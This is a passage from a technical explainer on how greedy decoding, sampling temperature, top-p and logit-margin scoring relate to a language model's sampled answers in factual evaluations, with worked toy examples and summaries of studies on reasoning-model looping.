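# Greedy decoding and logit margins as proxies for a language model's sampled answers in factual evaluations

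## How a model's scores become an answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Evaluators test its factual reliability by asking it questions with known answers and reporting the share it gets right. Users usually receive sampled answers, which are generated partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Many factual evaluations instead use one answer generated without randomness, or compare the scores the model gives to a few candidate answers without generating any text. Both methods are proxies, measurements that take less work and stand in for the sampled answers. How well they do so depends on how the model's scores become text. The question "What is the capital of France?", with Paris and Lyon as the candidate answers, illustrates the process.

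### From logits to a token

Models read and write in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose the prompt is "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". The model processes it and gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The logit measures how well an internal summary of the text so far lines up with a vector that training has attached to the token, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out in detail. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

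$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can choose. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens and invented logits, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.0 | 95.0% | 77.4% | 54.6% |
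| The | 2.5 | 4.7% | 17.3% | 25.8% |
| Lyon | 1.0 | 0.24% | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Marseille | 0.0 | 0.03% | 1.4% | 7.4% |

This example overstates Lyon's probability to make the arithmetic easier to see. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses "The capital of France is" as an example of a highly predictable position, where the probability is concentrated on very few tokens.

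The difference between two candidates' logits at the same position is the logit margin, here 3.0 in favour of Paris. At *T* = 1 the difference between their log-probabilities is the same number, because taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts one constant from every logit and the constant cancels. At temperature *T* the odds of Paris against Lyon as the next token are exp(3/*T*) to 1: about 20 to 1 at *T* = 1, and about 400 to 1 at *T* = 0.5. (Going from there to how often whole responses say "Lyon" takes further assumptions.)

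In the same expression, all the probability moves to the top token as the temperature *T* falls towards zero. Relative to the top token, every other token has weight exp(−gap/*T*), where the gap is how far its logit lies below the highest one. The gap is positive, so the weight goes to zero as *T* does. At *T* = 0.1, "The" already has a probability of only about three in ten million. In the limit, the model chooses its most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The formula can't be used at *T* = 0 because it would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal note that software usually treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to decode greedily or nearly so. They also point out that if two tokens tie for the top, the mathematical limit splits the probability between them, whereas greedy decoding picks one by a fixed rule. Apart from ties, greedy decoding and temperature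 zero are the same in principle, though numerical noise can make two temperature-zero runs produce different text.

At any positive temperature, the software draws each token at random. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draws a random number and takes the token whose piece contains it. At *T* = 1, Paris covers 0 to 0.774, "The" covers 0.774 to 0.947, and Lyon covers 0.947 to 0.986, so a draw of 0.31 gives Paris and a draw of 0.96 gives Lyon. The software appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits, and the loop repeats until the response ends. Greedy decoding runs the same loop but always takes the most probable next token. Aboulalaâ stresses that the resulting text is not necessarily the most probable one overall.

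Deployed systems often exclude the least probable tokens before drawing one. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws a token from the set.

### The answer distribution

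Responses that start with different tokens can give the same answer, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" do. The relevant quantity in a factual evaluation is the answer distribution, which is the share of sampled responses that give each answer to a question, with different wordings of the same answer counted together.

In the toy case, suppose that at *T* = 1 a response that opens with a city's name gives that city as its answer, and a response that opens with "The" goes on to name Paris 98% of the time and Lyon 2% of the time. Paris is then the answer in about 94.4% of responses, of which 77.4% open with "Paris" and 16.9% open with "The" (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Lyon is the answer in 4.2% and Marseille in 1.4%.

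The answer distribution depends on the prompt and sampling settings as well as the model's weights. At a temperature of 0.5, Lyon's share drops to about 0.24%. At a temperature of 1 with top-p sampling at *p* = 0.9, it drops to zero, because Paris and "The" together already pass 0.9 at the first token, and Paris passes it alone at the point where the longer sentence names a city. A different prompt would also change the shares. Asking for a single word, for instance, would lower the logit of "The". A claim that a model "says Lyon 4% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the prompt and all the sampling settings, including the temperature and any truncation rule such as top-p.

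Sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation follows the model's own probabilities exactly, and Aboulalaâ recommends it for studying the model itself. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) use this setting in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* to estimate a model's expected performance, averaging the scores of several responses to each question. Users may not get this setting, however. According to Aboulalaâ, deployed conversational systems use top-p by default, usually combined with a temperature.

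### Four ways to read off an answer

The rule by which an evaluation obtains an answer from a model is its readout. Four of them matter for factual questions.

*Greedy text* is the response that greedy decoding writes. On the toy numbers it is "Paris", every time.

*Sampled text* is one or more responses drawn under stated sampling settings. In a hundred responses drawn at *T* = 1, roughly 94 would answer Paris and 4 Lyon, and a second hundred would give slightly different counts.

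*First-token scoring* uses a different prompt, which lists the options under letters, such as "A. Paris, B. Lyon". The evaluator compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and takes the more probable letter as the model's choice, without generating any text. The probabilities in the table above don't apply to this prompt, and the result now depends on whether the model can match a city to its letter as well as whether it has learned the fact.

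*Whole-answer scoring* compares the candidate texts themselves. For a question *x* and a candidate *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the score is the log-probability of the whole candidate:

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

Some evaluations divide the sum by the candidate's length. For the toy question, the scores are −0.26 for "Paris" and −3.26 for "Lyon", so Paris is chosen by the same margin as before, 3.0. Qian and colleagues distinguish a "cloze" prompt, which shows the model only the question, from a "hybrid" prompt, which also lists the possible answers without letters. In both cases, the evaluation scores the full text of each answer.

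These readouts differ greatly in speed, because a model can score a text much faster than it can write one. Writing a response of *m* tokens takes *m* runs of the network in a row, since each run needs the previous token, while scoring a given text takes only one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a single pass over a question with an answer attached returns the model's predictions at every position, from which the evaluator picks out the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The evaluator can also use that pass to tell whether greedy decoding would have produced exactly that answer, by checking whether each of its tokens was the top one at its position. A question with *k* candidates takes at most *k* passes, and fewer if some candidates are a single token long, because their probabilities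 can be read from a pass already made for another candidate.

| Readout | Passes through the network, per question | Answer extraction | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy text | one per token written | yes | no |
| Sampled text | one per token written, times the number of responses | yes | yes |
| First-token scoring | one | no | no |
| Whole-answer scoring | up to one per candidate | no | no |

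On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with four options each, first-token scoring needs 1,000 passes through the model and whole-answer scoring needs at most 4,000. Greedy responses of 50 tokens need 50,000 passes, and twenty sampled responses of that length per question need a million. Because software stores intermediate results, each further token takes less compute than the first pass over the prompt, but the difference in scale still helps explain why evaluations often use scoring or greedy decoding instead of repeated sampling.

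Besides being fast, scoring candidates avoids answer extraction, the step that finds the answer in a generated response using a pattern, a classifier or a second model acting as judge. Evaluators who use readouts without random draws also don't have to decide how many responses are enough. Biderman and colleagues point out that scoring works for small models and for models not trained to follow instructions, which may not produce usable text. They also argue that generated text is the more direct measurement, because people use these models by reading what they write.

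### What a harness does

Nearly everyone automates these steps with a harness, which is software that builds the prompts, runs the model, extracts the answers and computes the score. Biderman and colleagues maintain one of the best known, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* for Inspect, another harness, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a "solver" that answers each question and a "scorer" that grades the answers.

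The harness first loads a record containing the question, any answer options, and the correct answer. It then fills in a template that determines whether the prompt includes the options, how they are ordered and labeled, and whether a few solved examples come before the question.

The next step, the request to the model, determines the readout. In the harness of Biderman and colleagues, a factual task can request either the log-probability of a given string or text generated up to some stopping point. Generated text also depends on the sampling settings, which are easy to misread. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* page for Inspect lists four places where a user can set the temperature: the benchmark's own code, a function that modifies it, an environment file and the command line. Each overrides the ones before it. A temperature of zero left in a project's environment file therefore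 replaces the value in the benchmark's code, and someone who reads only that code will get the readout wrong. To collect sampled answers, a user can have Inspect run every question several times, in what it calls epochs.

If the model has written text, the harness extracts an answer from it. In one of the tutorial's examples, the prompt instructs the model to end its reply with a line that begins "ANSWER:", and the scorer searches for that line and marks a reply without it as incorrect. If the question were about the capital of France, the reply "It's Paris, of course" would be marked incorrect despite being right. A judge model can accept more varied wording, but it makes errors of its own, and in Inspect's standard grader for factual answers the judge is by default the same model that is being evaluated. Finally, the harness compares each answer with the correct one and averages the results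 over all questions.

Two harnesses can differ at any of these stages without either having a bug. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one model through three harnesses under nominally the same configuration and found that each harness scored a different kind of candidate.

### What a proxy has to predict

An evaluator who replaces sampled answers with a proxy that takes less compute may want to predict any of three things, and success at predicting one is weak evidence that the proxy will predict the others.

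The most modest use of a proxy is to stand in for the model's answer to a single question. It succeeds if its answer is also the one that most sampled responses give. Greedy text passes this test on the toy question, since both answers are Paris. The relevant evidence is the agreement rate, the share of questions on which two readouts give the same answer.

Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of a benchmark score. If every question on a benchmark behaved like the French one, greedy text would score 100%, while sampled responses would average 94.4%. This difference of 5.6 percentage points is the accuracy gap. The gap can also be zero when the readouts disagree on many questions. If two readouts each get 80 out of 100 questions right but miss entirely different ones, their verdicts differ on 40.

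The frequency of a rare answer is the hardest quantity to estimate. Lyon's 4.2% share doesn't appear in greedy text, and it can't be inferred from a high agreement rate or a small accuracy gap. Sampling finds Lyon only with enough draws. Twenty responses would miss it about 42% of the time, and a hundred would miss it about 1% of the time. At *T* = 0.5, where Lyon's share is 0.24%, a hundred responses would miss it in nearly four cases out of five. Estimating that share requires either far more samples or a calculation from the model's probabilities, which must then be shown to match the sampled results.

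## What the greedy answer says about sampled answers

Simple algebra shows when greedy and sampled answers will produce similar benchmark scores and how much the scores can differ otherwise.

### From answer shares to scores

For question *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the share of sampled responses that give the correct answer. (A response that refuses, or stops before reaching an answer, counts as not correct.) A single sampled response is correct with probability *p*ᵢ, so over *N* questions the expected score of sampled responses is the plain average:

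$$A_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i$$

Suppose for now that greedy decoding always gives a question's most common answer, the one with the largest share of sampled responses. Greedy accuracy is then the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. A correct answer with a share above one half is always the most common, but a share of 0.3 is enough if the wrong responses are spread over many different answers, each with a smaller share.

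Let *K* be the set of questions whose most common answer is correct. The accuracy gap is

$$A_{\text{greedy}} - A_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in K}(1-p_i) \;-\; \sum_{i \notin K} p_i\right]$$

On a question in *K*, the greedy answer scores 1 and a sampled answer scores *p*ᵢ on average, which adds 1 − *p*ᵢ to the gap. On every other question, the greedy answer scores 0 and a sampled answer averages *p*ᵢ, which subtracts *p*ᵢ from the gap. The greedy score is therefore too high if the 1 − *p*ᵢ terms sum to more than the *p*ᵢ terms, and too low if they sum to less. Greedy answers alone are not enough to calculate either sum.

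Three invented benchmarks of 100 questions each show the possibilities:

| Benchmark | Correct answer's share | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Chance that one sample gives the greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly known | 0.9 on 60 questions, 0.6 on 20, 0.3 on 20 | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Popular errors | 0.9 on 50, 0.4 on 50 | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Mirror image | 0.8 on 50, 0.2 on 50 | 50% | 50% | 80% |

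In "Mostly known", the last 20 questions each have one wrong answer with a share of 0.5, ahead of the correct one at 0.3. Greedy text therefore gets 80 questions right. Sampled text averages 54 + 12 + 6 = 72. Greedy decoding picks up 14 points on the questions where the correct answer leads and forgoes 6 on the rest. The chance of a match comes from adding up the shares of the greedy answers, whether right or wrong: 54 + 12 + 10 = 76. (The verdicts match slightly more often, 80% of the time, because on the last 20 questions a sample can be wrong in a different way from the greedy answer.)

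In "Popular errors", the greedy score understates sampled accuracy by 15 points overall, rather than overstating it. On half the questions, a single wrong answer has a share of 0.6 and the correct answer has 0.4, so greedy decoding is always wrong while sampled responses are right 40% of the time. A model that has learned both a common misconception and the truth would show this pattern.

In "Mirror image", the greedy answer has a share of 0.8 on every question, but it is correct on half of them and wrong on the other half. Greedy and sampled accuracy are equal because greedy decoding's gain on the first half cancels its loss on the second, even though one sampled response in five differs from the greedy answer.

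The chance that a sampled answer matches the greedy one limits how far apart the two scores can be. If a single sample gives the greedy answer 76% of the time, the verdicts differ at most 24% of the time, so the scores differ by at most 24 percentage points. The greedy score alone is far less informative. If a model has a greedy accuracy of 80% on a test with four options per question, its sampled accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. The low end is a quarter of 80, because the most likely of four answers has a probability of at least 25%. The high end is 80 plus half of 20, because a correct answer that isn't the most likely has a probability of at most 50%. Few real models will be near either end, but finding where a given model falls requires sampled responses or the model's probabilities.

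Lowering the temperature pulls the sampled score towards the greedy one, but slowly. Suppose that each question in "Popular errors" has just two possible answers, each a single token, and that the shares in the table hold at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 the odds between the two answers are squared. The easy half of the benchmark rises from 45 points to 49.4 and the hard half falls from 20 to 15.4, so sampled accuracy barely moves, from 65% to 64.8%. Sampled accuracy drops to 55.8% at *T* = 0.2 and 50.9% at *T* = 0.1. For this benchmark, the greedy score would be a very poor estimate of the accuracy of a product that samples at a temperature as low as 0.5.

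### How greedy text misses the most common answer

Everything above assumes that the greedy answer is the most common sampled answer. This is often true but not guaranteed, and it can fail in two ways.

The greedy answer can differ from the most common sampled answer when an answer splits its probability over several wordings. Suppose that a model's possible responses to the question about the capital of France are "Lyon" with probability 0.40, "Paris" with 0.35 and "It is Paris" with 0.25. Sampled accuracy on this question is 60%, because the last two responses are both correct. Greedy decoding picks the most probable first token, which is "Lyon", so its accuracy is zero.

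Temperature matters here too, because it can change the most common answer even when the model and prompt stay the same. If the words after "It" are close to certain, Paris still leads at *T* = 0.5, with about 54% of responses, but Lyon overtakes it somewhat below *T* = 0.4.

The second failure occurs because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. For example, a model might answer "London" with probability 0.45, "New York" with 0.30 and "New Delhi" with 0.25, where each answer has only one wording and "New" is a single token. London is the most common answer, but "New" is the most likely first token, with probability 0.55. Greedy decoding therefore picks "New", then the likelier continuation, "York", and produces an answer that only 30% of samples give.

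Aboulalaâ calls greedy decoding myopic for this reason, and contrasts it with sampling from the model's own probabilities, which has no such defect.

A search for the single most probable complete text would fix the London example but not the Lyon one, where "Lyon" is the most probable text. Aboulalaâ argues more generally that maximizing a text's probability is the wrong aim. Every rule for choosing a text assumes something about how bad different mistakes are. Taking the most probable text assumes that every text other than the right one is equally bad, so if the right text is "Paris", "It is Paris" is as wrong as "Lyon". Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead picks the text with the lowest expected error under a measure the user chooses. It would choose Paris if that measure treated the two wordings of Paris as one answer.

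Strictly, the formula for greedy accuracy describes majority voting, in which an evaluator draws many responses to each question and keeps the most common answer. Greedy decoding approximates that vote with less compute. The two give the same answer when each possible answer is one token long and has only one wording. Asking for a one-word reply roughly meets these conditions. The two can diverge more as responses get longer.

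### Measurements on short answers and on arithmetic

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured the accuracy gap on seven benchmarks, using GPT-4-Turbo and several smaller open-weight models. For each question they generated one greedy response and 16 to 128 sampled ones, at temperature 1 with no truncation, and compared the greedy score with the average score of the samples. Newer models have long since replaced all the models tested, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is useful.

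Three of their benchmarks are especially relevant here. MixEval has 4,000 questions with known, mostly short answers. MMLU-Redux has 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key rechecked by hand. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems. On MMLU-Redux, the model reasoned in text and then stated its choice in a sentence, so the greedy and sampled answers are both generated text, not first-token scores.

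| Model | MixEval, greedy / sampled | MMLU-Redux, greedy / sampled | GSM8K, greedy / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.2 / 88.8 | 82.6 / 82.4 | 84.5 / 83.8 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 81.9 / 81.8 | 83.2 / 82.2 | 85.4 / 81.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 / 72.5 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.8 / 70.0 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 45.9 / 42.0 |

On the two knowledge benchmarks, the greedy and sampled scores in this table differ by less than three points, and either one can be higher. On arithmetic, the greedy score is higher for every model. The difference is larger for Qwen2-7B, which scored 83.5 on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 72.0 with sampling, and for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, which scored 63.1 and 36.5. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-8B scored 58.5 with greedy decoding and 31.8 with sampling.

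A gap of this size can change which model ranks higher. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests, compares each response with a baseline model's. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B scored 23.7 and Llama-3-8B scored 23.5. When Song and colleagues sampled the responses, Llama-3-8B led by 18.4 to 16.1.

GPT-4-Turbo's scores of 82.6 and 82.4 are good evidence that greedy text is a good proxy for that model's sampled score on that benchmark, but weaker evidence about individual answers. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, as they do in "Mirror image", and the averages don't show how often a sample agreed with the greedy answer on the same question.

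Llama-3-8B shows the opposite pattern on MMLU-Redux, with sampled text scoring 2.9 points higher than greedy text. The algebra allows two explanations. On many questions, the model may have sampled the correct answer fairly often but one particular wrong answer more often, or greedy text may have missed the most common sampled answer on a fair number of questions. Song and colleagues leave the anomaly unexplained. The average scores can't show which explanation is right, but the share of samples giving each answer to each question would.

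Their most striking example is a GSM8K problem that Qwen2-7B's greedy response got right, while 89% of 128 sampled responses got it wrong. The problem asks how many of ten karate classes, which cost $60 in total, a boy can miss without the cost per class attended exceeding $10. The correct answer is 4.

The printed responses suggest that the model didn't know how to solve this problem, rather than that sampling spoiled knowledge it had. The four wrong samples shown give four different answers (10, 1, 16 and 9), so the correct answer may well have been the most common one with a share of only 11%. The greedy response reached 4 by working out that a class costs six dollars and then subtracting that 6 from the ten classes, which mixes dollars with classes and gives the right number by chance. Greedy decoding counts this question as correct, but a user who asked it would nearly always have received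 a wrong answer.

### Why short factual answers are steadier

A one-word factual answer often depends on a single choice. If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.98 at that point, 98% of samples say Paris. A chain of reasoning makes many such choices in a row. Suppose that it contains *m* critical steps, that a sampled token keeps the chain on track with probability 0.98 at each, and that no slip is ever repaired. The whole chain then survives with probability 0.98 to the power *m*:

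| Critical steps | Share of samples that stay correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |

Greedy decoding takes the leading token at each of these steps. If that token is always right, greedy text is correct at any length, and the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy grows as the chain gets longer. This reproduces the pattern on GSM8K, where the models could do the arithmetic in the sense that their leading token at each step was usually right. In actual chains, an error is less likely to ruin the answer than the table assumes, since a model can correct it later.

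Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, located some of these critical steps. They define the "sampling risk" at a given point in a text as the accuracy of continuing greedily from there, minus the average accuracy of drawing one token at random and then continuing greedily:

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[R([x, v])\right]$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *v* is the sampled token, [*x*, *v*] is the text with that token added, and *R* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The definition isolates how much one randomly sampled token can hurt the correctness of the final answer.

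Researchers took 100 responses in which Llama-3.1-8B had correctly solved a GSM8K-style problem by greedy decoding, and examined the positions where its top token was a whole number. In one problem about sports equipment, the greedy response gives the cost of the cleats as 20 and reaches the correct total of 115. Replacing the token 20 with 30 leads to a total of 105, even though every later token is chosen greedily. Risky positions tended to be those where the model spread its probability over several tokens.

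Because all 100 greedy responses were correct, this analysis could only find cases where a randomly sampled token made the answer wrong. It explains why those errors happen, but doesn't measure how often sampling gives a correct answer when greedy decoding gives a wrong one.

Song and colleagues found that scores were steadier on MMLU-Redux than on GSM8K, even though the MMLU-Redux responses were longer, by a factor of about 1.7 for GPT-4-Turbo and 2 for Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding. Length alone therefore doesn't explain how steady the scores are. They attribute the steadiness to the small number of possible answers. That seems right, but the sampling-risk result suggests a further reason. A number in an arithmetic chain feeds into every later calculation, so changing it changes the result. Most of the words in an explanation of why Canberra rather than Sydney is the capital of Australia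 could be different without affecting the answer.

An evaluator has more reason to trust greedy text as a proxy for sampled answers when the answer is short, there are few possible answers, and the correct one doesn't depend on intermediate results. Even then, samples reliably match the greedy answer only for facts the model has learned well. If asked for the year of an obscure treaty, a model may spread its probability over a dozen years. The greedy answer is then just the most probable year, and few samples will match it.

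### Greedy decoding in reasoning models

The older results suggest that greedy text slightly overstates how well a model's sampled answers do on problems that need several steps. For reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, greedy text often understates it. *Light-R1* (2025), a report on training such models, cites Song and colleagues as the source of the older practice of evaluating with greedy text. It reports that long-reasoning models generally do better when sampled, and that people commonly deploy them at a temperature of 0.6. Evaluating sampled answers may require many responses per question, and *Light-R1* uses 64.

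The main reason is that a reasoning model can loop under greedy decoding, repeating the same passage and never stopping. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained any 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

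At temperature zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model (trained on text R1 wrote) looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it was distilled from, looped in 4%. Looping declined for every model in the study as the temperature rose.

A greedy response that loops until it hits the token limit usually contains no final answer, so the evaluation harness marks it wrong. Greedy accuracy then falls below sampled accuracy, even on questions where most samples are correct. The algebra assumes that greedy decoding gives the most common sampled answer, and looping violates this assumption more severely than split wordings do because the greedy response gives no answer at all.

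Pipis and colleagues trace looping to errors in what the model has learned, and one of their mechanisms works in the same way as the Lyon example. Suppose that, at some point in a solution, the training texts continue with a productive step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the model hasn't learned to distinguish the productive step from four other candidates, its best prediction spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each candidate 0.14, while going back keeps its full 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, even though the five steps together are more probable. When it reaches the same point again, the probabilities are nearly the same, so it goes back again.

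They also identify a second mechanism that doesn't depend on this difficulty. When several good steps are about equally likely, small errors make the model slightly favour a few of them, usually the same ones each time a similar point comes up. Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a fixed choice. Repetition then makes further repetition more likely, because the model assigns a higher probability to continuing a passage the more often that passage has already appeared.

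Raising the temperature gets a model out of these loops but doesn't fix their cause. In a small graph puzzle that the researchers built to isolate the first mechanism, a model trained in the hard setting scored below chance at temperature zero and only about chance at higher temperatures. Among the real models, students wrote longer responses than their teachers even at high temperatures. Greedy decoding isn't the only cause of the loops either. In one case, Pipis and colleagues took the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before it got stuck and had its teacher continue from there, also greedily, and the teacher made progress without looping.

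Most of the models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones, with difficulty ranked by accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it, which happened more on easy problems because they found the answer to those more often. A greedy evaluation would therefore mark such a model wrong on questions it can solve.

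Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and holding top-p at 0.9. Changing the temperature alone changed accuracy by up to 15%. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. Separately, changing top-p at a fixed temperature of 0.8 changed accuracy by up to 8%. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points, and some of this variation is noise from sampling. Higher temperatures still had an advantage on all three benchmarks, including the one with 500 questions.

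Published scores for reasoning models come from both greedy decoding and sampling. A survey by Hochlehnert and colleagues of how developers evaluated their models on AIME 2024 lists temperature 0 for the s1.1 and LIMO models, 0.6 for DeepSeek's distilled models and 0.7 for OpenThinker-32B. Differences between those scores therefore partly reflect the decoding settings.

Their remedy is to find the best temperature for each model and compare the models at those temperatures. That is reasonable for ranking capabilities, but for predicting what users will see, the relevant temperature is the one the product uses, whether or not it maximizes the score.

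Some researchers still prefer greedy decoding because it is easier to reproduce. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) used it in the main experiment for reproducibility and to avoid overestimating the model's performance, although sampling at temperature 0.6 with 32 runs raised the scores of both the new model and the baseline, mainly by reducing repetition. But DeepSeek recommends those sampling settings for this kind of model, and if users follow the recommendation, the greedy score underestimates the performance they get.

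The developers' own instructions now mostly point away from greedy decoding:

| Model | Recommended sampling settings | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | temperature 0.5 to 0.7 | prevents endless repetition and incoherent text |
| Qwen3, thinking mode | temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | greedy decoding can degrade performance and cause endless repetition |
| Gemini 3 | temperature 1.0 | lower values may cause looping or worse results in mathematics and reasoning |
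| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | none given |

DeepSeek says that its advice on R1 also applies to benchmarking. Qwen's *Quickstart* for Alibaba's Qwen3 models warns, "DO NOT use greedy decoding". Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* says that tuning the temperature often helped with earlier models, but that Gemini 3's reasoning works best at the default. The settings for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page from vLLM, which makes a widely used program for running open-weight models. None of these pages gives measurements, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments on looping. They do show which settings developers intend users to run. For the two newer families in the table, that is temperature 1, which is far from greedy decoding.

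It is uncertain how much of this carries over to factual questions, because the experiments on reasoning models used mathematics. Most models looped less on easier problems, and a chain of thought has fewer places to get stuck when a question needs only recall. Pipis and colleagues also found that the instruction-following versions of the Qwen and Phi-4 models looped very little. Qwen's warning applies only to thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought first. When that mode is off, Qwen only suggests a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.8. An evaluator who still runs a reasoning model greedily on a factual benchmark can at least count the responses that reach the token limit without giving an answer. On those questions, the greedy score reflects a decoding failure, and the model may well know the fact.

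## Reading the answer from the first token

An evaluation that generates no text can't loop or hit a token limit. First-token scoring is the fastest method of this kind and, unlike a greedy response, also shows how far ahead the top letter is. If the model begins its responses with a letter, this lead determines how often sampled responses will choose each option.

### From a margin to a share of sampled answers

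Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, lists "A. Paris" and "B. Lyon", and ends with "Answer:". As with the city names earlier, the sum by which the softmax divides is the same for both letters and cancels, so the odds of A against B are exp(*m*/*T*) to 1, where *m* is the logit margin between the letters. If every response opens with one of the two letters, their probabilities sum to one, and the share of sampled responses that choose A is

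$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m/T)}$$

| Margin *m* | Leading letter's share at *T* = 1 | Leading letter's share at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.97% |
| 7 | 99.9% | over 99.999% |

The temperature enters only by dividing the margin, so a single pass through the model gives the shares at every temperature.

With more than two options, each rival letter takes its own part of the probability. If A leads option *k* by *m*ₖ, then

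$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+\sum_k \exp(-m_k/T)}$$

At *T* = 1, a logit lead of 2 over a single other letter gives A 88% of responses, but a lead of 2 over each of three other letters gives it only 71%. An evaluator who records only the margin over the second-highest letter will therefore tend to overestimate the leading letter's share.

First-token scoring usually counts only the top letter and discards each letter's share. Averaging the correct letter's share over the questions would give the expected accuracy of sampled answers. The shares also cover answers that sampling would rarely produce, such as a letter whose logit is 7 below the top letter's, which has a share of about 0.09% at *T* = 1.

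### Where the formula breaks down

All of this holds only if the model gives its answer in the first token, tokens other than the option letters have little probability, and no truncation rule removes a letter.

Qwen's recommended settings with thinking off are a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. At that temperature, the formula gives a letter whose logit is 1 higher than the other's a share of 81%. Because this exceeds 0.8, software that applies the temperature before top-p discards the other letter, and every sampled response chooses the leader. The formula predicts that 19% of users will see the other letter, but truncation reduces that share to zero.

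A conversational opening causes larger errors. Suppose the model starts its response with "Sure" 97% of the time, "A" 2% and "B" 1%. The margin is log 2, or 0.69, so first-token scoring picks A and the formula gives it a probability of 67%. But if the responses that open with "Sure" go on to choose B nine times out of ten, B is the answer in about 88% of all responses. The margin is accurate only for the 3% of responses that open with an option letter. Refusals have the same effect, since "I can't help with that" also starts with a token that isn't an option letter. Even a response that starts with "A" may not be choosing option A, because "A" is also an English word.

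Reasoning models nearly always fail the first condition, because they write a chain of thought before answering. An evaluator can let the model finish reasoning and then read the margin at the point where the letter appears, but that margin applies only to that chain. Suppose seven out of ten sampled chains end with a margin of 8 in favour of A, and the other three with a margin of 8 in favour of B. The model would look almost certain from any one chain, yet it answers A in only 70% of responses. Estimating that share requires averaging over many chains, which takes most of the compute that sampling would.

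A model can also split the probability of one choice across several spellings. Suppose the next token is "B" with probability 0.30, "A" with 0.28, "a" with 0.12 and "b" with 0.05. Comparing only the capital letters gives B a narrow lead. Adding the spellings together gives 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, so A is the more common sampled answer. Many tokenizers also treat a letter with a space before it as a separate token, and two software packages may not score the same one.

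Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, pool spellings in a system that picks which of three statements correctly describes an image. To score "True", they add up the probabilities of five tokens that differ in capitals and leading spaces, then take the logarithm:

$$\ell(S) = \log \sum_{s \in S} p_s$$

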